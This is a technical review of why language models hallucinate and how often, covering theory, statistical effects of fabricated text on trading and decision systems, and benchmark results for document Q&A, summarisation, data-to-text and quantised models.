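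The row on arbitrary facts matters most. The prompt determines the answer when a post gives the total of the orders, so the floor no longer applies, but a model that writes that a pension fund was selling has to recall or guess. The identity of one morning's seller is an arbitrary fact, much like what Alexa Wilkins had for lunch. Byrd's request for product knowledge also left the model to recall or guess, and it produced the two-year-old iPhone chip. Asking for background in a prompt therefore encourages the kind of error that the theory predicts.

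Errors about what is in the prompt need a different explanation, which Kalai and colleagues call "poor models". They asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open-weight model, how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK. In ten trials it answered 2 or 3. The question contained all the information needed, but the model receives the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K rather than as separate letters. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, spelled the word out and got it right. In the formula, err_test cannot fall below the lowest error rate that any model of the same type could achieve, however much data it trains on. Adding up ten orders from their tokens may be a similar problem for a model with 1 billion parameters, although nobody has calculated that minimum for a real model.

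A strong association can also override what the prompt says. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give the example of someone who lives 50 meters from a car wash and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models say to walk, because training text links short distances with walking, and so the car stays at home. Hu and colleagues model this as a contest between two associations, a frequent one and the one that the prompt supports. Roughly, the odds of the wrong answer are

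P(wrong)/P(right) ≈ (frequency of the misleading association / frequency of the right one) × c

where c compares how strongly each association leads to its own answer. Their theorem assumes that c is at least 1. It also assumes that, once the two candidates are in play, the rest of the prompt does not shift the odds between them. That comes close to assuming the failure it is supposed to explain. Hu and colleagues accept that the assumption breaks down if the model has often seen the two candidates together and learned which one matters when.

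Their experiments don't depend on the theorem. They wrote 500 everyday questions, each with a tempting wrong answer, and models from four companies got between 3.6% (Gemini) and 36.4% (DeepSeek) of them wrong. In a second set, 2,925 questions described a scientist in terms that fitted two people, then added a fact that ruled one out. Error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2% across eight setups when the models had only the two names to choose between. The models made many of these errors even though they answered correctly when asked about the relevant facts separately.

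These questions were designed to mislead, so the rates would be lower for ordinary prompts. The mechanism fits some of the earlier errors, such as Llama 4 Scout's correction of a deliberately wrong date for the Battle of White Mountain. It might also explain the invented sell-off that Byrd described. Posts about a run of sell orders often mention dumping and big round numbers, and ten small orders could be enough to prompt the same words. But Byrd did not test this, and one post is weak evidence.

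### Memory, abstention and small models

A small model has less room for facts. Wang, Xu and Guo (2026), in *The Cost of Compression*, consider facts with ten equally likely answers. Storing one of these exactly takes log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, so a memory of 160 bits holds 48 of them. If the same memory has to cover 96 facts, their formula implies that the model will get at least 26% of them wrong, even though it saw them all in training. If it stored 48 facts exactly and guessed the rest, it would get about 45% wrong. So if accuracy is all that counts, a small memory is best used to store every fact imperfectly. But the model then has no clear boundary between the facts it stored and the questions it should decline to answer.

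Wang and colleagues tested the idea by teaching made-up facts to Qwen3-8B, a model small enough to run locally. With a fixed amount of trainable memory, the model made more errors on facts it had seen when it was taught more of them. They suggest, by analogy, that facts in a long prompt compete for limited attention. If the analogy holds, a prompt with a whole day's orders should produce more misreadings than a prompt with ten orders.

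Guo and Li (2026) reached a related conclusion in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*. When a model with limited memory judges whether claims are true, the most efficient strategy is to give some false claims high confidence rather than abstain or forget. Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts*, quantified this for cases where true claims are rare. If a model accepts every true claim and has R nats of information per fact (one nat is about 1.44 bits), it must also accept at least a fraction e^(−R) of the false ones. The minimum is 5% at three nats per fact and 0.7% at five. A stricter threshold would accept fewer false claims, but it would also reject some true ones. Both results concern idealized random facts, but they agree with Thinking Machines' finding that extra computation did not make up for Inkling 2 Mini's lack of parameters on factual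 tests.

Small models store fewer facts, which would do less harm if they abstained from questions they couldn't answer reliably. OpenAI suggests that abstaining can be easier for small models than for larger ones. A model that can't process Māori can abstain from every question in it, whereas a model with some ability in Māori has to estimate whether that ability is enough. This is plausible for a whole language, but the evidence on ordinary questions is less encouraging.

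In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on questions with and without answers. Just before each model wrote its first token, they took the highest score among tokens that begin an answer and subtracted the highest score among tokens that begin something like "I don't know". A positive difference means the model is leaning towards an answer, and the sign matched whether the model then answered or declined 97.6% of the time. On average, the models leaned towards answering 27% of the questions that had no answer. The figure was 11% for the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 and 41% for the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3.

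The difference was usually smaller for unanswerable questions, so the models carried some information about which questions those were. When an answerable question was paired with an unanswerable one, the difference was larger for the answerable one 81% of the time on average, compared with 50% by chance. The worst result was 64%, from Llama 3.2 3B on questions about a supplied passage. Byrd used that model, and a passage without the answer resembles an order log that does not name the seller. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones of the same family.

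Nguyen and colleagues traced the problem to a small part of each network, typically about 5% of its components. Components in the earlier layers make the model more likely to answer, and later ones make it less likely, but often not by enough to change the outcome. Strengthening the later components, even by a factor of 1,000, hardly helped. But a small separate program that read the activity of all these components chose correctly between answering and abstaining 12.2 percentage points more often than the models did.

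A model can hallucinate even when it has learned the relevant fact. In *A Geometric Analysis of Small-sized Language Model Hallucinations*, Ricco, Onofri and colleagues (2026) put 200 questions about recurring events to ten models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, 150 times each. For many questions, the same model gave both right and wrong answers. A system that generates one post per batch of data samples the model only once, so it may get a wrong answer where another sample would have been right. However, the models had only been pretrained, and another model labelled the answers, agreeing with human annotators 88% of the time.

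A system can have the model attach a confidence to each post and discard the doubtful ones, but this works only if confidence is generally higher for true posts than for false ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) explains that calibration does not guarantee this. A model that is right 60% of the time and reports 60% confidence in everything is perfectly calibrated, but any cutoff will keep all of its posts or none of them.

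### What the text can carry

Suppose a faulty post gets through and another program reads it. Let Y be whatever the decision depends on, such as whether the price will fall in the next hour. Let X be everything in the prompt and T the text that the model writes. Mutual information, I(Y; X), measures how much X reduces uncertainty about Y. If the model's weights are fixed, it computes T from X and some random picks that have nothing to do with Y. It follows that

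I(Y; X) = I(Y; T) + I(Y; X | T)

The last term is the information about Y that the orders contain and the text leaves out. It cannot be negative, so I(Y; T) cannot exceed I(Y; X). This is the data-processing inequality. Wang and colleagues use it in their proof about memory. Nguyen and colleagues apply it inside a model, reasoning that if the difference in scores separates answerable from unanswerable questions, the internal state that produced it must contain at least as much information about whether a question is answerable as the difference does.

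For a decision system, the inequality means that rewriting the data cannot add evidence about the case. An ideal reader would always decide at least as well from the orders as from the post, even if the post is more vivid.

The inequality covers everything in the prompt, though, which can include more than the designer has in mind. Byrd's day trader posts took their tone from the next real order, so they could carry information about the near future that was not in the ten orders. A model's weights can also contain information from after the simulated date. If its training text covered the dates in a backtest, a company name and a date in the prompt may be enough for it to write with hindsight. The posts will then look more useful in the backtest than they would be in live trading.

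Generated text can help real readers because they are not ideal. Byrd's sentiment agent only added up labels for tone, so it could not use a raw list of orders, but a program like that could use a sentence such as "sellers outnumber buyers." Even false text might help a weak reader, as when invented molecule descriptions raised scores in one of the experiments on decision systems. An improvement after adding generated text therefore does not show that the text is accurate. Ordinary code could also count buyers and sellers and pass on the result, so a fair trial would compare the generated text with the code's output.

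### Random errors and errors that lean one way

Suppose the reader is a forecasting program that estimates how much the price moves for each share sold. If the posts report the true volume plus a random error, unrelated to the volume or the price, the program will underestimate the effect:

estimated slope = true slope × s_X² / (s_X² + s_U²)

Here s_X is the standard deviation of the true volumes and s_U is that of the errors. Statisticians call this attenuation. If s_X is 100 shares and s_U is 50, the estimated slope is 80% of the true slope. If s_U is also 100, it is 50%. The program then responds too weakly to volume, but on average still in the right direction.

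Fabrications differ from small measurement errors because the model may replace the true figure altogether. The damage depends far more on the size of the invented figures than on how often they occur, so an error rate alone is a poor guide to it. If 10% of posts contain an invented volume that looks like a typical real one, the estimated slope falls by only 10%. But suppose true volumes average 120 shares with a standard deviation of 50, and 1% of posts report 10,000 shares instead. The invented figures then add far more variation than the real ones contain, and the estimated slope drops to about 0.3% of its true value. Capping volumes at, say, 500 shares would make the drop much smaller.

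Errors that are correlated with the outcome are worse, because they can create a signal where there is none or reverse a real one. In general,

estimated slope = [cov(X, Y) + cov(U, Y)] / var(X + U)

where U is the error and cov stands for covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to rise together. If the errors move with the outcome, the second covariance is not zero, and collecting more posts only makes the program more certain of the wrong slope.

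Such errors arise easily when people generate training data. Suppose a developer asks a model to write posts that came before a price fall and posts that came before a rise. Because the prompt states the outcome, the model mentions an invented large sale in 10% of the first group and 2% of the second. If the groups are equally big, a classifier trained on these posts will learn that a post mentioning a large sale precedes a fall 83% of the time. In live use, the prompt cannot contain the outcome, so the invented sales no longer predict anything, but the classifier will still treat them as a sign of a fall. A test on held-out posts from the same batch would not reveal the problem, since they contain the same pattern.

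### Rare events

Many automated decisions wait for something unusual, such as a large sale, and even a low rate of invention can then be a serious problem. Suppose a system writes one post for each short window of trading, and 2% of the windows really contain a large sale. The posts report 95% of these sales and invent one in 5% of the other windows. Over 10,000 windows:

| | Windows | Posts that report a large sale, 5% invention | Posts that report a large sale, 1% invention |
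|---|---|---|---|
| Large sale took place | 200 | 190 | 190 |
| No large sale | 9,800 | 490 | 98 |
| Share of reports that are true | | 28% | 66% |

At a 5% invention rate, the posts are right about large sales in 95% of all windows, which would look respectable on a benchmark. But 72% of the reports of large sales are false, so a program that sold on every report would usually be wrong. It would make money only if a correct sale earned at least 2.6 times what a mistaken one lost.

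Catching more of the real sales hardly helps in this example. If the posts reported all 200 of them, the share of true reports would rise from 28% to 29%. To make 90% of reports true, the model would have to invent a sale in no more than about 0.2% of quiet windows.

Another idea is to generate two posts for each window and act only if both report a sale. If the errors are independent, both posts invent a sale in 0.25% of quiet windows, and 88% of the double reports are true. But the errors may not be independent, because the same model writes both posts from the same orders. If a model that has invented a sale once does so again half of the time, both posts are wrong in 2.5% of quiet windows, and only about 42% of the double reports are true.

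### Many posts from one model

The same difficulty affects any system that averages a large number of posts in the hope that their errors will cancel out. Let s² be the variance of the error in a single post, and r the correlation between the errors in any two posts. The variance of the average error over n posts is

s² [r + (1 − r)/n]

Only the second part shrinks as n grows. With 100 posts and r = 0.2, the bracket equals 0.208, so the 100 posts are worth about as much as five independent ones (1/0.208 = 4.8). The table gives the equivalent number of independent posts for some other cases.

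| Correlation between errors | 10 posts | 100 posts | 1,000 posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 9 | 50 | 91 |
| 0.05 | 7 | 17 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

The posts the system generates can never provide more information than 1/r independent posts would, however many there are. A local model that writes thousands of posts an hour may therefore add very little after the first few dozen. The formula also covers only variation around the model's average error. If the model exaggerates selling by 10% on average, generating more posts does not reduce that exaggeration.

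No published estimate of r exists for Byrd's posts, and it probably varies with the kind of error. Ricco and colleagues found that wrong answers to the same question were more scattered than right ones, which suggests that invented details differ from one draw to the next. But they measured the overall similarity of the answers, and posts can differ in content while making the same mistake in tone. For example, three posts might blame a pension fund, a lawsuit and a rumor about the chief executive, but a program that measures only sentiment would count all three as negative. Using several models might lower the correlation, though perhaps not by much, because Ricco and colleagues cite research that found over 70% similarity between the outputs of different models.

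## Benchmark tests: answering questions from supplied documents

One way to measure how often models guess at what a prompt leaves out is to give them documents and ask about things the documents don't mention. Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, did this with 35 open-weight models, including the two Llama 3.2 models that wrote posts in Byrd's trading study. The models processed and generated about 172 billion tokens in total. Roig works for Kamiwaza AI, which sells AI software to businesses. The benchmark is Kamiwaza's own, but none of the models tested are.

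### A test that starts with the answers

In the RIKER benchmark, a program fills a database with made-up landlords, tenants, employees, rents and dates, then inserts them into templates to produce leases, sales reports and staff evaluations. No language model writes any of the text. The database contains every correct answer, so the program can mark replies against it without an LLM judge. The program can also produce a fresh set of documents at any time, so models can't have memorised them.

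An earlier paper, Roig (2025), in *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems*, sets out the questions and the three main scores:

| Score | Questions | Example | Calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Facts in a single document | "What is the monthly rent?" | Share of right answers |
| Aggregation | Facts spread over several documents | "How many leases does Lessor X have?" | Share of right answers |
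| Fabrication | Things the documents do not contain | The pet deposit in a lease with no pet clause | Share of wrong answers |

Grounding here means only accuracy on a single document. The fabrication questions are trick questions whose only correct answer is "Unknown", "N/A" or something equivalent. Some ask about people who don't appear in the documents but whose names come from the same pool as the names of those who do. Roig doesn't count aggregation errors as hallucinations, because a wrong total may come from a missed document or bad arithmetic.

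A model that replied "Unknown" to every question would get a perfect fabrication score of 0%, so that score means little without the grounding score. Some questions also include instructions such as "Reply with only the number", which could raise the fabrication score by nudging a model to give a number instead of "Unknown".

### Results at 32,000 tokens

Roig ran each model eight times at each of four temperatures. The shortest prompts were about 32,000 tokens long, or 110 documents in the 2025 version of the test. The table shows each model at the temperature that gave it the best overall accuracy.

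| Model | Grounding | Fabrication | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 97.7% | 1.9% | 96.3% |
| Qwen3 4B (2507) | 88.2% | 25.9% | 75.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.0% | 53.0% | 72.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.0% | 40.0% | 34.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 50.8% | 42.3% | 18.1% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 15.0% | 47.5% | 5.9% |

GLM 4.5 was the best of the 35 models, but it is far too big for a home computer. Even with each model set to the temperature at which it fabricated least, the median fabrication rate was about 25%.

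Both models Byrd tested did badly. The 1-billion-parameter Llama found only 15% of the facts in the documents, yet its fabrication rate was close to that of the 3-billion-parameter version. A model could produce that combination by often answering "Unknown" regardless of the question, so the similar fabrication rates don't mean the two models are equally reliable.

Small gaps between models are weak evidence that one is better than another. The published percentages are consistent with a set of about 126 trap questions, and repeating the same questions eight times doesn't enlarge that set. With that many questions, a 25% rate has a standard error of nearly 4 percentage points.

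Qwen3 4B's 25% fabrication rate applies only to questions that the documents don't answer. If one question in twenty were of this kind, the model would invent an answer to about 1.3% of all questions. It would fail on another 11% that the documents do answer, though some of those failures might be a harmless "Unknown". Missing or misreading facts would then be the bigger problem for this model.

The figures also can't be used as the error rate that Byrd never counted, because ten stock orders take up a few hundred tokens at most and Roig tested nothing shorter than 32,000. The small Llama models might do much better with so little to read, but Byrd's prompts never invited them to say "Unknown", which could lead to more errors.

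### Finding facts and declining to invent them

Llama 3.1 70B and GLM 4.5 Air, a smaller relative of GLM 4.5, were about equally good at finding facts in the documents, scoring 90.2% and 91.5% on grounding at their best temperatures. But Llama fabricated answers to 49.5% of the trap questions, compared with 3.4% for GLM 4.5 Air, a difference that the grounding scores alone don't show.

Roig concludes that resistance to fabrication comes from training and that a model's family predicts it better than its size. The Llama 3.1 models fit this fairly well, with best-case fabrication rates of 40.0% at 8 billion parameters, 49.5% at 70 billion and 26.5% at 405 billion. But Roig did not test the comparison statistically, and family is also a rough predictor, since rates among the Qwen3 models range from 7% to 57%. The best evidence for the role of training is probably that the original Qwen3 4B fabricated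 57.4% of the time, while the revised version, labelled 2507, did so 25.3% of the time with the same number of parameters.

Size looks more important in newer models, at least among the small ones. Lewis (2026), in *Benchmarking Information Retrieval and LLM Hallucination with RIKER*, ran the benchmark on 91 models for Signal65, a research firm that works with Kamiwaza and lent Roig the servers for the earlier study. The results for the Llama models that both tested were similar to Roig's, though this was hardly an independent replication. Here are the results for some newer models that people can run locally, again at 32,000 tokens. The fabrication rates are 100% minus the accuracy Lewis reported on the trap questions.

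| Model | Grounding, no reasoning | Fabrication, no reasoning | Fabrication, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 71.5% | 75.1% | Not tested |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 76.0% | 44.4% | 19.4% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 96.0% | 18.7% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 96.0% | 9.9% | 2.9% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 98.4% | 10.6% | 8.2% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 99.1% | 14.4% | 28.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 92.4% | 6.9% | 9.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 97.3% | 7.5% | 4.7% |

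A 9-billion-parameter model that reasons before answering now fabricates less often than all but one of the models in Roig's study. Within the Qwen3.5 family, fabrication falls steeply as models grow to 9 billion parameters, then levels off over the next range of sizes. Models below about 4 billion parameters still seem a poor choice when the data may have gaps.

Qwen3.6 27B is an exception. With reasoning switched on, it had the highest grounding score of all the models Lewis tested, 99.7%, but its fabrication rate doubled to 28.4%. A newer version or more reasoning doesn't guarantee fewer fabrications. Lewis's list doesn't include Qwen3.8-27B, Muse Glimmer or Inkling 2 Mini, and the Qwen3.6 result is a good reason not to guess their scores from those of older related models.

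### Longer prompts

Roig also used prompts of 128,000 and 200,000 tokens. At 128,000, the best-case fabrication rate rose for 19 of the 26 models tested and fell for seven. It rose from 1.2% to 3.2% for GLM 4.5 and from 42% to 57% for Llama 3.2 3B. GLM 4.6 deteriorated the most, with a rate of 7% at 32,000 tokens, 14% at 128,000 and 70% at 200,000. No model had a rate below 10% at 200,000 tokens.

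Llama 3.2 1B apparently improved, from 47% to 28%, but it was so poor at finding facts that this says little about its reliability.

The newer results are less alarming. Lewis reports that accuracy on trap questions fell by an average of 2.8% between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, and by 9.8% at 200,000. Accuracy on aggregation fell far more, by 16.5% and 25.6%. With reasoning, Qwen3.5 9B fabricated answers 2.9% of the time at 32,000 tokens, 3.3% at 128,000 and 8.8% at 200,000. So up to 128,000 tokens, model choice matters more than prompt length, but keeping prompts short is still worthwhile for a program that needs totals or comparisons.

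### Temperature zero

Roig compared four temperature settings (0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0) across 90 combinations of model, prompt length and hardware. Zero, the setting usually recommended for factual work, gave the best overall accuracy in 60% of the combinations but the lowest fabrication rate in only 47%. Roig takes this as evidence that setting the temperature to zero can increase hallucination for most models.

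A temperature of zero won 47% of the time, compared with the roughly 25% expected if temperature made no difference. The other 53% is split among three higher settings, so zero was still the best single choice for avoiding fabrication unless nearly all of those wins went to one of them. The differences were mostly small, with a typical gap of about 2 percentage points in overall accuracy between the best and worst temperatures at 32,000 tokens.

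A better argument against temperature zero is that it can trap a model in a loop. Once a repeated phrase becomes the most likely continuation, greedy decoding keeps choosing it, while a little randomness can break the pattern. At a context length of 128,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B ran on until it hit the output limit in 14% of its answers at temperature zero and 2% at temperature 1. For Llama 3.2 3B at 32,000 tokens, the figures were 3.2% and 0.2%. Most models rarely looped at 32,000 tokens, so zero is a reasonable starting point for a short post about a few orders, but the program reading the posts needs a way to recognise an answer that is stuck in a loop.

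### Summaries and other faithfulness tests

Models score much worse on trap questions than on summaries. Vectara, a company that sells search and question-answering software, has run a leaderboard since 2023 that scores models on how often their summaries contain material the source doesn't support. An older edition from August 2025, copied at Ecosyste.ms, lists hallucination rates of 2.7% for Qwen3-4B and 2.4% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which Lewis didn't test. In Roig's test, the original Qwen3 4B fabricated answers to more than half of the trap questions.

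Both results can be right, because a trap question asks for information the document doesn't contain, which a summary can leave out. Writing a post about ten orders is closer to summarising, unless the prompt asks why the sellers are selling, which the orders don't show.

The summary figures depend on an automatic detector, though. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, by Tamber, Bao and colleagues, the team behind the leaderboard, acknowledges limitations in current detectors. Vectara has since moved to a larger and harder dataset, so scores from the old and new leaderboards are not comparable.

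Other tests give a rough ranking of current models. *aiXamine* (2026) found Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 competitive among open-weight models on FaithEval, which tests whether a model sticks to the text it is given. A model listed as GPT-120B, presumably gpt-oss-120b, did badly on a separate test of whether repeated answers agree. When Kochelka and colleagues had models turn small sets of facts into sentences, gpt-oss-120b, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5 9B all averaged above 4.7 out of 5 for faithfulness on facts they took to be true. The much smaller Gemma 4 E2B averaged about 4, and Qwen3 1.7B about 3.7. LLM judges assigned these scores, so the gap between large and small models is more informative than the exact values.

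### What quantisation does to faithfulness

Most of these results come from models at or near full precision, whereas people at home usually run 4-bit versions. Lewis's tables allow a limited check at 8 bits, because they include both the standard weights and an 8-bit version for six models. At 32,000 tokens, fabrication rose by 1.3 to 5.0 percentage points in four of them, stayed the same in one and fell slightly in the other. The increase for Qwen3 14B was 4.6 points with one 8-bit version but only 0.4 with another, so the rounding method may matter, or some of the difference may be noise.

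Software can also quantise the key-value cache, the intermediate results that a model stores for each token it has read. This saves a lot of memory on long prompts. In *Faithfulness Is Not Free*, Asad, Bilal and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B the same questions and passages and changed only the precision of the cache. An 8-bit cache made almost no difference. Lewis's eight comparisons mostly agree. At 32,000 tokens, fabrication rose by no more than 1.2 points in any of them, but at 128,000 tokens it rose by 5.9 points for one model, Qwen3 Coder 30B.

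Answers were clearly worse at 4 bits. On one set of questions, 133 right answers became wrong and only 10 wrong ones became right. Among the answers whose correctness did not change, an LLM judge found that 231 had become less faithful to the passages and 24 had become more faithful. A test that only compared answers with a key would have missed this loss of faithfulness.

The 4-bit cache also made the model decline to answer less often. In a second set, each question needed evidence from at least two passages. Given only one passage, the model refused to answer 51% of the time with the full-precision cache and 32% with the 4-bit one. On the first set, up to 6% of its outputs were empty or stuck in a loop. Asad and colleagues tested a single older model, so the size of the effect could differ in other models, but a cache of 8 bits or more is the better choice when the text needs to be faithful.

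There is less evidence on 4-bit weights. *Secure or Suspect?* (2025) measured how often models recommended software packages that do not exist. For a model with 0.5 billion parameters, the rate rose from 54% at full precision to 99% at 4 bits. But this test depends on recalling package names from memory, and a model might lose that ability long before it loses the ability to copy a number from its prompt.

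*MAM-AI* (Ren, 2026) reports more encouraging results for an assistant that Ren built for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar. It runs on an Android device and uses a 4-bit version of Gemma 4 E4B to answer from passages in medical guidelines. LLM judges found it about as faithful to those passages as a leading cloud model, and roughly twice as faithful as another model of the same size. Ren also found that numerical precision barely affected the quality of answers. But output deteriorated on the device's graphics chip once the context passed about 5,000 tokens, so Ren capped the context at 4,096.

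Even a careful before-and-after comparison can mislead if quantisation affects how the scoring method works. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, tested eight models with under 2 billion parameters and scored the same multiple-choice questions in two ways. The two methods' estimates of quantisation's effect had a correlation of only 0.10, but it should have been about 0.77 if noise were the only source of disagreement. For models as small as Byrd's, a reported change of a few points after quantisation could therefore come from the scoring method.

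## Benchmark tests: describing numbers and records in words

Describing a table involves more than answering a question about a document. Such a question usually has one right answer, often in a single line. To describe a table, the model has to choose what to mention, attach each value to the right name and date, and sometimes work out a total or a trend that the table does not state. Byrd's models had to do all of this with share orders.

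In *Beyond Traditional Benchmarks* (2024), Kasner and Dušek tested how well three open models of about 7 billion parameters, Llama 2, Mistral and Zephyr, describe data in words. They collected new data from public sources so that the models were unlikely to have seen it in training. The models wrote descriptions of things listed in Wikidata (an online database of facts), ice hockey summaries, weather forecasts, phone descriptions and captions for health charts. Their texts generally read well, but over 80% contained at least one error of meaning, according to both human annotators and GPT-4.

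### The same test on newer models

Song, Efimov-Zhang and Gardent (2026), in *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data*, ran the test again with 100 inputs of each kind. They had no reference texts to compare with, so they used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 to check each text against its data and sort the errors into four classes. The instructions to GPT-5.1 include an example of a faulty description, written about the actor Aditi Bhagwat from data that contain only an occupation (television actor) and a date of birth (18 January 1981).

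| Class | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect fact | Contradicts the data | Born in 1991 |
| Not checkable | The data neither support it nor contradict it | "Popular", "Indian" |
| Misleading | Suggests something wrong in the context | "Used to be" an actor, as if the actor had died |
| Other | Irrelevant, repetitive or badly written | A remark that the data come from a knowledge graph |

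An incorrect fact is roughly a misreading of context. An uncheckable claim is either a fabrication or an addition that happens to be true. Omissions and sensible rounding did not count as errors.

The next table gives the average number of errors per text for models that had only a prompt and no extra training.

| Text | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikidata descriptions | 0.74 | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.12 |
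| Hockey summaries | 1.38 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| Phone descriptions | 1.22 | 1.17 | 0.49 | 1.05 |
| Health chart captions | 2.11 | 1.20 | 0.99 | 0.53 |
| Weather forecasts | 6.10 | 3.37 | 2.53 | 0.76 |

Weather was the hardest subject by far. The models had to summarize five days of temperature, wind, cloud and rain readings, several thousand tokens in all, in one paragraph. Even the 32-billion-parameter model made at least one error in 92% of its forecasts. The Qwen3 models date from 2025, so current local models may do better.

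Larger models improved mainly by contradicting the data less. Averaged over the five kinds of text, incorrect facts fell from 1.54 per text for the smallest Qwen3 to 0.50 for the largest and 0.14 for GPT-4.1. Uncheckable claims changed little, at 0.53, 0.35 and 0.47. Using a larger model therefore seems to protect much better against misreadings than against additions. GPT-4.1's phone descriptions show this most clearly, with about one incorrect fact per hundred texts but an average of one uncheckable claim in each. Some of those claims may well be true, since models are trained on plenty of writing about phones.

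### Short records

The hockey summaries are probably the nearest guide to how often Byrd's models got their orders wrong. The records average 335 tokens, about the length of a small batch of orders, and contain the teams, the season, the starting time and the goals in each period. GPT-5.1 found at least one statement that contradicted the record in this share of the summaries:

| Model | Summaries with an incorrect fact |
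|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 92% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 44% |
| Qwen3-8B | 24% |
| Qwen3-32B | 5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 1% |

A second judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, also gave 92% for Gemma 3 1B and a slightly higher 53% for Qwen3-1.7B. Byrd's two Llama models could be better or worse than these, but errors in the 650,000 posts are probably not rare.

The gap between the two smallest models is a reason to test a model on one's own records before using it. On the Wikidata descriptions, however, which are even shorter, the same two models contradicted the data in 15% and 16% of texts.

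### Fine-tuning and distillation

Song and colleagues fine-tuned models, which means training them further on examples of a task, using WebNLG, a collection of about 40,000 small sets of facts, each paired with a human-written text. This improved Qwen3-32B on every subject except phones. Qwen3-1.7B improved only on Wikidata descriptions, and its errors per weather forecast rose from 6.10 to 16.66.

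That jump partly reflects longer forecasts. The fine-tuned model's forecasts averaged 767 tokens, compared with 126 before, and had fewer errors per token. WebNLG texts state every fact in their input, and a small model that has learned to do the same may list every weather reading. The share of forecasts with at least one error fell slightly, from 99% to 96%. Human annotators who checked 12 of the weather inputs also counted fewer errors per forecast after fine-tuning (3.42) than before (3.89).

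Distillation worked much better. A large teacher model writes texts about the kind of data that a small student model will face, and the student trains on them, so no person has to write examples. Here the teacher was Qwen3-32B, with or without the WebNLG training, and the student was Qwen3-1.7B.

With only 100 teacher-written examples per subject, the results were mixed. Students of the fine-tuned teacher got worse at forecasts, phone descriptions and chart captions. Song and colleagues then made more examples from the same 100 records by cutting them into smaller pieces, which are easier for the teacher to describe correctly, and by altering some values or swapping them between records. This produced about 65,000 examples for Wikidata and 2,200 for weather. Collecting 500 real records instead of 100 generally helped less than adding these examples.

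The table compares Qwen3-1.7B before and after distillation, using the version that Song and colleagues selected for each subject. The human counts cover 12 inputs per subject.

| Text | GPT-5.1's count, before | After | Human count, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikidata descriptions | 0.74 | 0.10 | 1.11 | 0.56 |
| Hockey summaries | 1.38 | 0.03 | 1.50 | 0.22 |
| Phone descriptions | 1.22 | 0.65 | 1.47 | 0.69 |
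| Health chart captions | 2.11 | 0.36 | 1.92 | 0.72 |
| Weather forecasts | 6.10 | 2.01 | 3.89 | 1.67 |

By GPT-5.1's count, the student made fewer errors than GPT-4.1 on everything except weather. Both judges found that the student covered more of the important content than the untrained model did, so it did not reduce errors by leaving things out. The selection used GPT-5.1's error counts, which makes the results in the left half of the table look slightly better than they should. The human counts are less affected by this and show smaller but still large improvements.

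Forecasts remained a problem. As an example of the distilled model's output, the paper includes a forecast for Goulding, Florida. It gives 7.46°C and overcast skies for 4 January, but that reading is from the evening of the 3rd. The data for the 4th show clear skies at 6 a.m. and noon. The forecast also predicts heavy rain on the 7th, although all four readings for that day are overcast and dry.

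Training the student took an hour or two on one data-center graphics card, and generating the teacher's texts took up to 12 hours per subject. That is practical for someone who needs thousands of posts from one type of record. However, the student is specialized for that type, and its error rate on others could be quite different.

### Small sets of facts

Much of the difficulty described so far comes from long or crowded data. Kochelka and colleagues gave models only one to nine facts at a time, each in the form "subject, relation, object", and asked for a sentence or two that stated all of them and nothing else. The facts came from Czech and Slovak Wikipedia. Nine open-weight models each wrote 11,388 texts in English, Czech, Slovak and Upper Sorbian, a language with about 25,000 speakers. Kimi K3, a large open-weight model, scored the texts' faithfulness from 1 to 5.

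| Models | Faithfulness in English | In Upper Sorbian | Texts with unsupported information | Texts with a reversed relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large: Qwen3.5 122B, gpt-oss-120b | 4.97 | 4.85 | 0.6–0.7% | 0.4–0.8% |
| Medium: Gemma 4 31B and E4B, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3.5 9B | 4.94 | 4.29 | 1.3–2.4% | 1.3–1.8% |
| Small: Gemma 4 E2B, Tiny Aya 3.35B, Qwen3 1.7B | 4.70 | 1.43 | 3.6–12.8% | 2.6–2.9% |

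The last two columns cover all four languages. They give ranges because the paper splits the texts by whether the model itself treated the facts as true, false or fictional.

In English, the medium models were almost as faithful as the large ones, and even the small ones did fairly well. Small models look much worse in the overall averages because many of them could not write Upper Sorbian. For a simple job in a major language, a model of 9 billion parameters may be enough. Most models did worse when the input contained more facts. Qwen3 1.7B averaged 3.69 on single facts and 3.25 on sets of four or more, while gpt-oss-120b stayed at about 4.95.

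Reversed relations are rarer than hallucinations in small models, but they could be expensive in a trading system. In one input, Ferdinand d'Este was the voice of Rákosníček, a cartoon character. Gemma 4 E2B wrote "Ferdinand d'Este voiced by Rákosníček". Both names came from the input, but the output reverses who voiced whom. The same error in a post about a share deal would swap the buyer and the seller.

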